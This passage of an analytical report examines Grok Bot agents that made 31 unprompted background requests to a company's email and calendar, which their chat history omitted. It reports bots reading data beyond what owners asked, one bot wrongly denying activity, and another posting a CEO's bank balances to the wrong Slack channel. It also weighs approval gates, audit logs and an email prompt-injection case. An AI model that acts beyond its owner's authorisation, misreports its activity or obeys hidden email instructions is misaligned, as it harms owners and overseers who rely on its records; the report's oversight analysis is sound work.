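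The designers also explained why the product shows so little of what a bot is doing. They tried several ways of displaying the cloud computer and found that making it more prominent encouraged people to supervise the bot. So they moved it into the background, on the principle that "the interface should ask less of the person". That is a reasonable aim for people who want to delegate, but it means that fewer owners will be watching when a bot does something unexpected, and owners will depend more on the record of what it did.

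On 2 October xAI gave each user's primary bot the ability to find tasks and offer to take them on, according to *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The bot asks whether the owner wants help and starts once the owner agrees. This is very close to what the second NewCore bot did when it offered to take on a recurring task. The feature was released a month before NewCore wrote to support, so version 1.0 isn't needed to explain the requests. If the two NewCore bots were their owners' primary bots, the requests look like a by-product of this feature, but it explains less if they weren't, because primary bots make most of these offers.

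xAI also gave new users a brief notice during onboarding, which at least reaches people who would never open a company's blog.

SpaceXSI presented initiative as one of three main improvements in version 1.0, along with bots that a team can share and better performance on complex work. 钛媒体, summarising the company's description, writes that a bot draws on its owner's goals, priorities and project context to spot work. A bot in charge of a product launch might notice that the deadline is close and start preparing material. This description comes closest to disclosing background reads, because the bot has to learn about the deadline from somewhere. But "project context" could mean what the bot remembers from earlier jobs, and an owner could be happy with that without expecting a new search of the mailbox.

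### Two dates for one release

The 1.0 announcement is dated 2 November, two days before NewCore wrote to support. But 钛媒体 reported on 12 November that xAI had released the version early that morning, when it was still 11 November in California. Even allowing for the time difference, there is an unexplained gap of nine days between the two dates.

钛媒体 also described users' comments under the launch video, so it was probably not repeating old news. xAI often releases features gradually, and it may have announced 1.0 on 2 November but released it widely on the 11th. It may also have put the wrong date on the page. The best compromise is probably to date the announcement to 2 November and the wider release to 11 November, although the earlier date comes from a single line on a web page.

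The choice between the two dates for version 1.0 may not matter much for the requests. *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (2026), which AI agents wrote for the French news site Le Fil IA from an Ars Technica report, reports that when the owner asked about the requests, the bot replied that it had been idle during the night from Thursday to Friday. If that night came before NewCore contacted support on Wednesday 4 November, it was 29–30 October at the latest, earlier than either date for version 1.0.

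### Auto Review and a read nobody asked for

Auto Review is the control an owner would most expect to catch such a request. xAI changed its description of the feature during the autumn, so what it had told users depends on the date.

In late October, xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* described Auto Review as evaluating tool calls and computer actions before they run. By 23 November, xAI had added a sentence to the page: "Most actions run on their own." An owner who read the October text could easily have thought the check was stricter than it was.

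Each time the bot is about to run a command or use a connected app, a model decides whether to stop the action. If it does, an approval card appears in the chat with the proposed action and its inputs. Owners can influence the decision by writing rules in plain words. An "Allow automatically" rule lets a matching action through unless the review finds another reason to stop it. An "Ask first" rule always stops a matching action, and it overrides an "Allow automatically" rule if both match. According to the November page, owners can write up to 20 rules of each kind.

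If a NewCore employee had written the rule "Ask first before reading my email or calendar", a literal reading of xAI's description suggests it should have applied to background reads. A calendar search uses a connected app, and xAI doesn't exempt reads. The bot would have put a card in the chat and waited. With the owner asleep, the card would have expired and the search would not have run. The expired card could still have shown the next morning that the bot had tried to read the calendar, in which case a free setting would have done much of what the gateway did.

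There are several reasons to doubt that it would have gone so smoothly:

- In October, xAI stored an owner's rules on their desktop and synced them to the bot's cloud computer. Calls to remote MCP servers leave from Cursor's servers instead. If the software checked the rules only on the cloud computer, it could have missed those calls. By 23 November, xAI was saving the rules to the owner's account.
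- The rule is blunt. It would also stop the bot when the owner asked what was on tomorrow. A narrower rule, such as "ask first unless I have just told you to look", works only if the reviewing model knows what started the turn. xAI's November text is encouraging here, since Auto Review now takes account of the owner's own messages and does not treat text in an email as a request.
- A model can misjudge whether a rule applies. xAI itself warns that Auto Review should not replace giving a bot as little access as possible.

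The bigger problem is that owners won't write a rule against something they don't know about. xAI also suggests that owners start with "read-only tasks", which is good advice for preventing damage but leads owners to think of reading as safe.

All 31 requests reached NewCore's gateway. If Auto Review was on for the two accounts, as it is by default, it either let them all through or never examined them. An owner could find out which by connecting an unimportant calendar, adding an "Ask first" rule for it and leaving the bot alone for a week. If requests reach a gateway without a card appearing in the chat, the rule does not cover background checks.

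xAI's *Settings and notifications* describes a firmer control, which lets owners switch off individual tools within a connected app. If an owner switches off the mail search tool, the bot can't use it, no matter what started the turn. That includes turns where the owner asks for a search, so this control mostly suits people who don't need the tool.

xAI has also changed how long a card lasts. In October, a card from work that had started without the owner expired after about 10 minutes, whereas the later figure is 30. NewCore's three-minute hold was therefore closer to Grok Bot's own practice in October than the later figure suggests.

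### Support's answer and the new switch

NewCore wrote to Grok Bot support on 4 November. Support replied the next day that the requests came from automatic checks and that no setting could disable them.

xAI's support reply is the best evidence that the requests came from xAI's servers and not from an intruder or a forgotten routine, because xAI runs those servers. But whoever wrote the reply may have recognised a familiar pattern without looking up the 31 requests in the server records.

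It also left owners with few options. They could disconnect the accounts, which would stop the useful work too, or tell the bot in chat to leave the apps alone. xAI encourages the second approach for other unwanted behaviour. xAI's *Message and collaborate* tells owners who want to stop bots from messaging each other that "There is no switch for this", and advises them to give the instruction in chat and ask each bot to remember it.

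Such an instruction might stop the requests without stopping the background checks. A check would still start, but if the bot had saved the instruction, the software could include it in the context of the new turn, and the model might then end the turn without calling any tools. This would be less reliable than a switch because it would depend on the model following its notes every time.

A proactive messages setting appeared on 12 November. It is on by default, and turning it off disables background checks.

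It is less clear who can change it. Presumably the owner can, but xAI did not list the switch when it updated its settings page on 13 November. On the same page, xAI explains that an administrator can require Auto Review for a whole team and lock the option that routes a bot's web traffic through an employee's desktop. A company would want to know whether an administrator can also turn off background checks for everyone or whether each employee has to do it.

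The name "Proactive messages" is also unhelpful because it sounds like the setting controls how often the bot writes. An owner who enjoys the suggestions could leave it on without realising that it also controls what the bot reads. xAI provides a separate notifications switch for each bot, which controls alerts. Turning that off means the owner hears less from the bot, but it may not reduce how much the bot reads.

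### Whether NewCore's report led to the switch

xAI support said on 5 November that no setting existed, and xAI added one a week later. NewCore did not publish its report until 17 November, so xAI cannot have been reacting to the published version, though it may have expected one.

But xAI was changing the product often. 钛媒体 lists new features on October 2, 11 and 22. At that speed, the team could have built the switch in response to a complaint, but it could equally have been planning it since October. The switch also appeared within about a day of the wider 1.0 release that 钛媒体 described, and a release that promotes initiative is a natural time to add a way to turn it off. Other owners may also have complained.

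Support's statement that no setting existed is only weak evidence against a long-standing plan to add one, because support staff often don't know what the developers are about to release.

If a copy of the desktop app from before 4 November already contains the label for the switch, xAI had planned the switch before NewCore got in touch. A missing label would prove less, because an app can also fetch its settings from a server. xAI could settle the matter by publishing the date its developers began work on the switch. NewCore may have prompted the change or sped it up, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

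### What counts as an answer from xAI

Some reports say xAI answered, and others say it declined to comment or did not respond. Both can be true, because support answered a customer who had reported a problem, whereas journalists' questions normally go to a company's press office. Support explained how the product works but did not give a public position on whether it should work that way, so the reply shouldn't be quoted as the company's defense of the practice.

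xAI requires data storage for Grok Bot, but owners can opt out of training in their Cursor account settings. That choice affects how xAI uses data it already has, unlike the proactive messages setting, which determines whether a bot seeks data without being asked. Any action by Ireland's data-protection regulator over training would have no direct link to NewCore's case, in which the 31 requests returned nothing to train on.

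### The case for a feature

xAI's documents supply most of a defence. The company had advertised initiative since the first day of the beta and had described work that starts while the owner is away. People who connected their email to a product sold as an always-on teammate can't have expected it to sit still until they typed something. On this view Ubergizmo was right to put "by design" in its headline, and the design was no secret.

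The requests were also only attempts to read data. According to 钛媒体, a proactive bot asks before it starts a job, and sensitive operations still need approval. A bot can hardly make a sensible offer without first finding out what needs doing. If it had to ask before every look at the calendar, its owner would have to answer a constant stream of permission requests. Most bosses would expect a human assistant with access to their diary to check it in the morning without being told.

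Some users clearly want this. In the launch post, SpaceXAI quotes an employee in operations who at first checked on the bots every 15 minutes and now leaves them to work. An employee is not a neutral witness, but the preference is believable. For someone who regularly forgets to answer clients, a bot that finds the unanswered email at night may be the main reason to pay for the product.

This is a good argument for having background checks, but it does less to justify how xAI introduced them. The argument would still hold if owners had been given a switch from the start and could see in the chat that a check had run.

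### Notice, consent and the missing record

NewCore objects that a brief notice is not consent, and that owners could not see what the bots had done. An owner who missed the notice might still have learned about the checks from the chat history and decided whether to tolerate them, but the history did not record them.

Consent normally requires that people know roughly what they are agreeing to and can say no. xAI's general statements about proactive bots partly meet the first requirement. It is harder to argue that xAI met the second before 12 November because, according to its support team, even owners who understood the checks had no setting to refuse them and could only disconnect the accounts.

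*Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés* calls the behaviour "unauthorised and spontaneous", in translation. "Spontaneous" is fair, but "unauthorised" is disputed because the owners had authorised the connection and the bots used valid permissions. The owners had not, however, agreed to this use of the connection. Similarly, a neighbour with a key to water the plants has permission to enter the house, but most people would be unhappy if the neighbour came in at night to look for other chores.

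The second bot's owner had come closest to refusing, and the wording of the bot's reply supports NewCore's case. Le Fil IA quotes the bot, in French, as promising to stop proposing recurring checks. If "recurring checks" is a faithful translation, the owner had said no four times to something very similar to what xAI's servers then did anyway. Declining a routine may not technically affect those servers, but an ordinary person could reasonably believe it had settled the matter.

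People other than the owner also have an interest. An employee's Slack account contains colleagues' messages, and their mailbox contains clients' letters. A notice that the employee clicks past during onboarding doesn't inform any of those people, or the employer. Connected agents generally have this problem, but background reads make it worse because even the employee doesn't know when they happen.

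The background checks look intentional, given how support described them and that three months of marketing had promoted initiative. Their absence from the transcript is much harder to call a feature. On 12 November, xAI was still telling users that the transcript shows tool activity, with no exception for background checks. A week later, two days after NewCore published, SpaceXSI updated its page on routines but still did not mention checks that the company's servers start. Either xAI left the checks out of the transcript on purpose and its documentation was wrong, or the omission was a fault in the product.

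Better records would help enthusiasts as well as sceptics. 钛媒体 describes a Reddit user who built a team of 21 bots, including one to manage costs, and spent about $180 in one day on top of the subscription. The user suspected that much of the budget went on the bots messaging each other and rereading the company rules, but couldn't tell how much each bot had spent.

xAI already asks for consent in a comparable situation. When a teammate shares a bot, it asks before it uses another person's accounts, according to Cursor. xAI could put a similar question to owners about their own bots when they connect an account: may the bot read this when you haven't asked it to?

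## What a gateway log can and cannot show

As long as Grok Bot's own history omits background reads, finding them requires another record. A company may have a gateway log, as NewCore did, or audit logs from services such as Google Workspace, Slack and GitHub, which record activity in their customers' accounts.

### Who writes each record

xAI's software writes the agent's history. Neither of the other logs contains what the owner asked for, so the history is essential for deciding whether a request was unprompted. But xAI decides what goes into it and could leave entries out without the owner noticing. The 2025 versions of the MCP specification recommend that an agent's software log its tool calls for auditing. xAI could follow that advice on its own servers and still show owners none of the entries.

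A gateway log entry typically gives the time, the bot, the tool, the inputs and what the gateway did with the call. Some gateways also store the results, which makes the log a target for theft. Whoever runs the gateway controls its log, so the vendor or the customer's administrators could alter the entries. NewCore was the vendor, the customer and the publisher of the evidence, so no outsider had custody of it.

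One common way to make a log harder to rewrite is to add a hash to each entry, which is a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. A company that sends the newest code to an outsider every night can't change last week's entries without being detected, though it could still have written false entries originally.

Google, Slack and GitHub write their own audit logs, which are the most independent records because normally neither xAI nor the customer can edit them. But the logs mainly help administrators track sign-ins, new apps and changed settings, and they record only some reads. Google Workspace has a log that can show which app called which function on behalf of which employee. Slack offers audit logs only on its top plans, and they cover events such as app installations and file downloads, not every message read.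 GitHub's log for organisations mostly lists changes, although large customers can add API requests (calls from other software). A background check could therefore appear clearly in Google's log but not appear in Slack's.

### A calendar read at 3 a.m.

Suppose that a background check leads a Grok Bot to search its owner's Google calendar at 3 a.m. What each record contains depends on whether there is a gateway and what the gateway does with the call:

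| | Grok Bot's history | Gateway log | Google's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gateway | Probably nothing | No such log | A call by Grok Bot's app on the owner's behalf |
| Gateway logs and allows | Probably nothing | The search, marked as allowed | A call on the owner's behalf, probably by the gateway's app |
| Gateway holds | Nothing, judging by NewCore's two bots | The search, marked as held and then expired | Nothing |

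Without a gateway, Google's log offers the best chance of finding a background search. But the log is for administrators, so the owner would usually have to ask someone else to check it, and would first need a reason to ask. The entry also would not show whether the owner had asked for the search.

A gateway produces the most evidence when it logs a call and allows it, because two companies with no shared interest then each record the same event. Google's entry could be misleading on its own because the gateway usually holds the token for the calendar, so Google records the gateway's app and the employee's name and may not record Grok Bot. An administrator has to match the two logs by time to learn that an agent made the search.

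Holding a request keeps the data safe but leaves less evidence, because Google has nothing to log and the gateway log is the customer's only record.

### Checking NewCore's count

The services' logs can't confirm that the bots at NewCore made 31 requests. If Google's log showed no calendar calls during those five days, there could equally have been 31 held requests, five, or none.

Google's logs could test NewCore's other claim, that no request reached any data. If they show a calendar read on behalf of the same employee at one of the times the gateway recorded, the gateway probably did not hold every request.

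To confirm the total, xAI would have to match NewCore's entries against its own server records. xAI would presumably prefer a smaller number and NewCore a larger one, so a total they both accepted would be convincing. If NewCore rents its servers, the hosting company might also have a record of incoming connections. But encryption would hide which tool each call named, and one connection can carry several calls, so the number of connections may not match the number of calls.

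### What started the call

The gateway's entry for the 3 a.m. search doesn't include a reason. An MCP call doesn't have to identify the message, routine or background check that triggered the turn. The inputs sometimes help identify the source. A search for one client's name probably belongs to a job, but a search for all of tomorrow's events could come from almost anything.

A gateway could add a "reason" field to each tool and require the model to fill it in. That would help a person who has to approve the call, but the model's report about itself may be wrong, as the second bot's mistaken denial was. It would be better for xAI's servers to label each call with whatever started the turn, since the software that starts a turn already has that information.

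Companies have a similar difficulty with MCP in general. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, writes that the standard began as a way to connect one desktop app to local files and simple tools, and that its developers added authentication only later. Jason Keirstead of the cybersecurity company Simbian told Olvera that when thousands of employees' agents connect to company systems this way, "your identity traceability is now a total disaster". Keirstead works for a security vendor, so his strong language needs some discounting. But engineers at Snap, who had nothing to sell, ran into the same trouble while building tools for their own colleagues.

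### Calls that bypass the gateway

A gateway log records only the traffic that goes through the gateway. Copes lists three ways for a bot to reach an application: a plugin, an API or command-line tool, and the browser on the bot's cloud computer. An MCP gateway covers plugins if the owner has connected the gateway's version of the tool.

The browser is the biggest gap in what the gateway log can show. According to xAI, a bot that needs to sign in to a website first tries a login the owner saved in Grok Bot's password store, then a connected password manager, and only then asks the owner. It may therefore be able to sign in at night when nobody is there.

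In the example of the held calendar search, the bot could still open the calendar in its browser if the owner had once signed in to Google there. The gateway would log the expired request but not the successful read. Google might have a record of the earlier sign-in from an unfamiliar address, but probably not of every page the bot opened. Nothing in NewCore's account suggests that its bots did this, but a gateway log alone can't rule it out. The browser history on the bots' cloud computers would be worth checking.

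Employees can also connect an account directly, bypassing the gateway. An administrator can check for such connections in about ten minutes. *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) explains that Google's admin console lists every outside app that has reached company accounts, with the number of users and the services involved. Microsoft's equivalent shows the permissions that individual employees have granted. If a company sends all its agents through a gateway and Grok Bot still appears in the list under its own name, someone has probably connected it directly. The list wouldn't reveal a bot that uses an employee's saved password.

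### Shane Mac's bank balance

In October 2026 a Grok Bot posted the bank balances of its owner, Shane Mac, in the Slack of the software company he runs. Heaton recounts from a Business Insider article that Mac, a technology founder and investor, had set up a "CFO" bot with read-only access to his personal accounts to prepare a monthly report on them. Mac told the bot to report only to him, in a group chat of his bots called "My Personal Exec Team".

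On its first monthly run, the bot sent the report to the wrong Slack channel, "Exec-team". Mac's head of product thought Mac had meant to post the company's balance. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the message went out under Mac's name and included details of a home gym he was building, even the drains for the septic tank. Mac wrote that it had happened "last Thursday", which was probably 1 October.

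The published explanations of how the data got out differ slightly. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) links the leak to the bots' shared cloud computer. Heaton attributes it to Mac's work Slack connection, which he had set up for one bot but all his bots could use. The shared computer would matter most if the bot had posted through a browser already signed in to Slack. Either method could have put Mac's name on the message, so his name doesn't show which one the bot used.

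Heaton's explanation is more likely because it covers both which connection the CFO bot used and how the bot got it. According to that explanation, the bot read the balances through Mac's bank connection, the model wrote the report on xAI's side, and the report went out through the Slack connection Mac had made for another bot. How Mac had linked his bank is less certain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026) shows that Elon Musk promoted a new Finance integration for bank, card and investment accounts on 26 September. The date fits, but Mac could have linked his bank another way.

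Mac had asked for the report, so this wasn't a background check, but the bot sent it to the wrong place. The case is still a useful test of what a gateway can record. If Mac's company had run one for its Slack connections, the log would have contained the call that posted the message, with the channel and the full text, including the balances. It would not have shown where the bot got those balances, because Mac's personal bank accounts would hardly have gone through his employer's gateway.

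The gateway's copy could also have outlasted the message. When Mac complained, the bot replied that it was "checking Exec Team now and deleting it if it's still up". That was helpful to Mac, but an agent with permission to delete a mistaken message can also remove the most obvious evidence of the mistake. This is a good reason to keep a record that the agent can't edit.

Read-only access didn't help Mac either, because it only stopped the bot from moving money and didn't limit what the bot did with the figures afterwards.

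### The cost of asking first

A gateway that held every call for approval would have given Mac a chance to stop the post. But he might well have approved it, because he was expecting a monthly report for his exec team and the alert would have been about a monthly report for a channel called "Exec-team".

People are more likely to approve requests without reading them when they get many alerts. *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity* (McAteer, 2026) describes setting up a Grok Bot that checks for new customer-support tickets every 15 minutes. If each check made one call through a gateway like NewCore's, McAteer would get 96 alerts a day with three minutes to answer each one, and few people would keep reading that many for a week.

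About 32 of those checks would fall between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., and all of them would fail unless someone stayed up. A customer who wrote at 11.05 p.m. would wait until morning, even though the owner had set up the routine to prevent that delay. A useful routine at 3 a.m. and an unwanted background check look much the same at the gateway, so a blanket hold stops both.

Larger companies would find it impossible. Snap's 1.6 million weekly calls, at ten seconds each, would keep more than 110 people busy full time.

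Repeated requests can also wear down someone who is trying to be careful. In 2022, an intruder with a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. Uber said the contractor didn't approve the requests at first but eventually accepted one.

Software makers can reduce the number of alerts, but each method has a drawback. Grok Bot's approval cards often include an "Always allow" button, which saves a rule that lets similar actions run without another prompt. A tired owner who clicks it can therefore approve future requests along with the current one. The "Deny" button is better designed, since the bot won't try the action again or ask about it until the owner sends another message. Nobody refused NewCore's requests before they expired, so the bots may have received no signal to stop trying.

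When a bot only reads data, it would often be enough to let the call through and send the owner a summary each morning. An owner who learns that a bot searched the calendar at 3 a.m. can't undo the search but can prevent another. That seems reasonable for a calendar but inadequate for a mailbox containing legal advice.

Hidden text in an email can also mislead an assistant that reads it, a risk the owner may not expect. Heaton cites research by the security company Barracuda on phishing emails that contain such text. One contained an instruction for an assistant summarising the inbox to add an urgent task to change a supplier's bank details. If a background check reads that email at night, the false task could appear among the real ones in the morning. This is a good reason to hold mailbox reads while the owner is away, even at a company that allows calendar reads.

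Holding actions that send information out of an account is more worthwhile than holding most reads. These actions are usually rarer, so people are more likely to give each alert proper attention, and the harm is harder to reverse. A gateway with that policy would have held Mac's Slack post but let through all 31 requests at NewCore, leaving the log as the company's only protection.

### Narrower permissions, separate accounts and revocation

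An owner can also limit what a bot can reach, most obviously by granting it fewer permissions. A bot that only schedules meetings could work with a calendar view that shows when its owner is busy but leaves out event titles and guests. A request at 3 a.m. could then reveal that the owner is busy at ten, but not that the appointment is a job interview.

Making a connection read-only is less useful here, because the bots at NewCore were only trying to read. It does protect against more serious incidents, since the same connections can also be used to send email and change calendar entries, as Heaton points out.

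Companies can decide who may grant permissions. In Microsoft's system, an administrator can let employees approve any app, no apps, or only apps from verified publishers that ask for low-risk permissions. Heaton recommends the last option for small firms, along with a way for employees to request other apps. A complete ban tends to make people forward work email to personal accounts, where the company has even less control.

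Giving the bot a separate account would improve the logs more than any other change. xAI recommends "scoped service accounts", meaning accounts that belong to a piece of software and have limited rights. The company would create an account for the bot, and the employee would share one calendar with it. Google's log would then record a 3 a.m. read under the bot's account, so nobody would mistake it for the employee working late. The bot would also lose access to everything the employee hadn't shared.

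Keirstead objects that service accounts suit a bot "that is always doing the same thing every day", while an agent's tasks change. Each new task may need another permission, and after a few months the bot's account could have nearly as much access as its owner's. Someone has to review that access. Separate accounts also do little to isolate two Grok Bots with the same owner, because the bots share a computer.

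Revoking access is the surest way to stop further reads. After the leak, Mac disconnected Google, his calendars, his bank and his payment services. xAI advises uninstalling the connector, withdrawing the permission at the service itself, and signing out of websites on the shared computer. Deleting the bot isn't enough, because its files and browser sessions remain.

Dean Webb, who commented on Olvera's article, proposed a compromise in which an agent gets permission for a single operation and loses it as soon as the operation finishes. This would suit a background check well, since no permission would exist at 3 a.m. unless something had granted it. But if a person has to grant it each time, the owner has to answer alerts again, and if software grants it, the software needs information about what started the turn.

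For a company worried only about background checks, the easiest measure is to turn off the proactive messages setting. Ubergizmo reports that a team administrator can do this in the Cursor dashboard. It is still unclear whether the setting works as described.

### A test that would settle more

An independent group could use invented companies and its own gateway to test whether Grok Bot reads data without the logs recording it. The group would create 30 fictional employees, each with a Grok Bot and Google, Slack, GitHub and Notion accounts full of made-up data. Each account would include a unique phrase, such as the name of a client who doesn't exist. If a bot later mentions the phrase and no log shows how the bot found it, the bot has read it by a route the logs don't cover.

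Because an administrator controls the proactive messages setting, the employees should be in two teams of 15. One team starts with the setting on and the other with it off, and they swap after two weeks. xAI updates Grok Bot so often that someone comparing results before and after changing the setting could mistake the effect of an update for the effect of the setting. Since both teams run at the same time, an update should affect them equally.

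On the first day, every owner gives the bot the same small job. After that, the owners message it only at planned times. They set up one routine that searches the calendar at a fixed hour each night, and once a week they ask for a similar search in chat. These known searches test whether the logs record what the bot does. If Google's log misses the routine, a lack of background checks in that log doesn't show that none happened.

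The gateway should let most calls through, because NewCore's hold left it unknown whether successful background reads appear in a bot's history and how many more reads follow the first. It should hold calls for three minutes, as NewCore's gateway did, for five accounts in each team. Comparing the number of requests those bots make with the number the others make would suggest whether the hold raised or lowered NewCore's total.

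At the end, the group would match the three records for every call:

- A read that appears at the gateway and at Google but not in the bot's history would show that the history omits successful background reads too.
- A read that appears only at Google would suggest that the bot had bypassed the gateway.
- A call that the gateway allowed but that Google's log doesn't contain could mean that the call failed on the way or that Google doesn't log that kind of read.

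Logs can't show what started each turn, but the switch would help answer that. If unexplained requests occur while the setting is on, stop when it goes off, and return in the team that switches it on later, background checks are almost certainly the cause, and the group could conclude that without xAI's server records. If none of the 30 bots makes an unexplained request with the setting off, the true share of bots that would do so is probably below about one in ten.

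The group should run other always-on agents behind the same gateway, with the same accounts and jobs. Tangermann mentions Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as products that ask for this kind of access. OpenClaw would be especially useful because, as McAteer explains, its users run the central software themselves. The group could look up what started each OpenClaw turn and check its guesses from the other logs.

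The whole test would take about a month and put nobody's real mail at risk.
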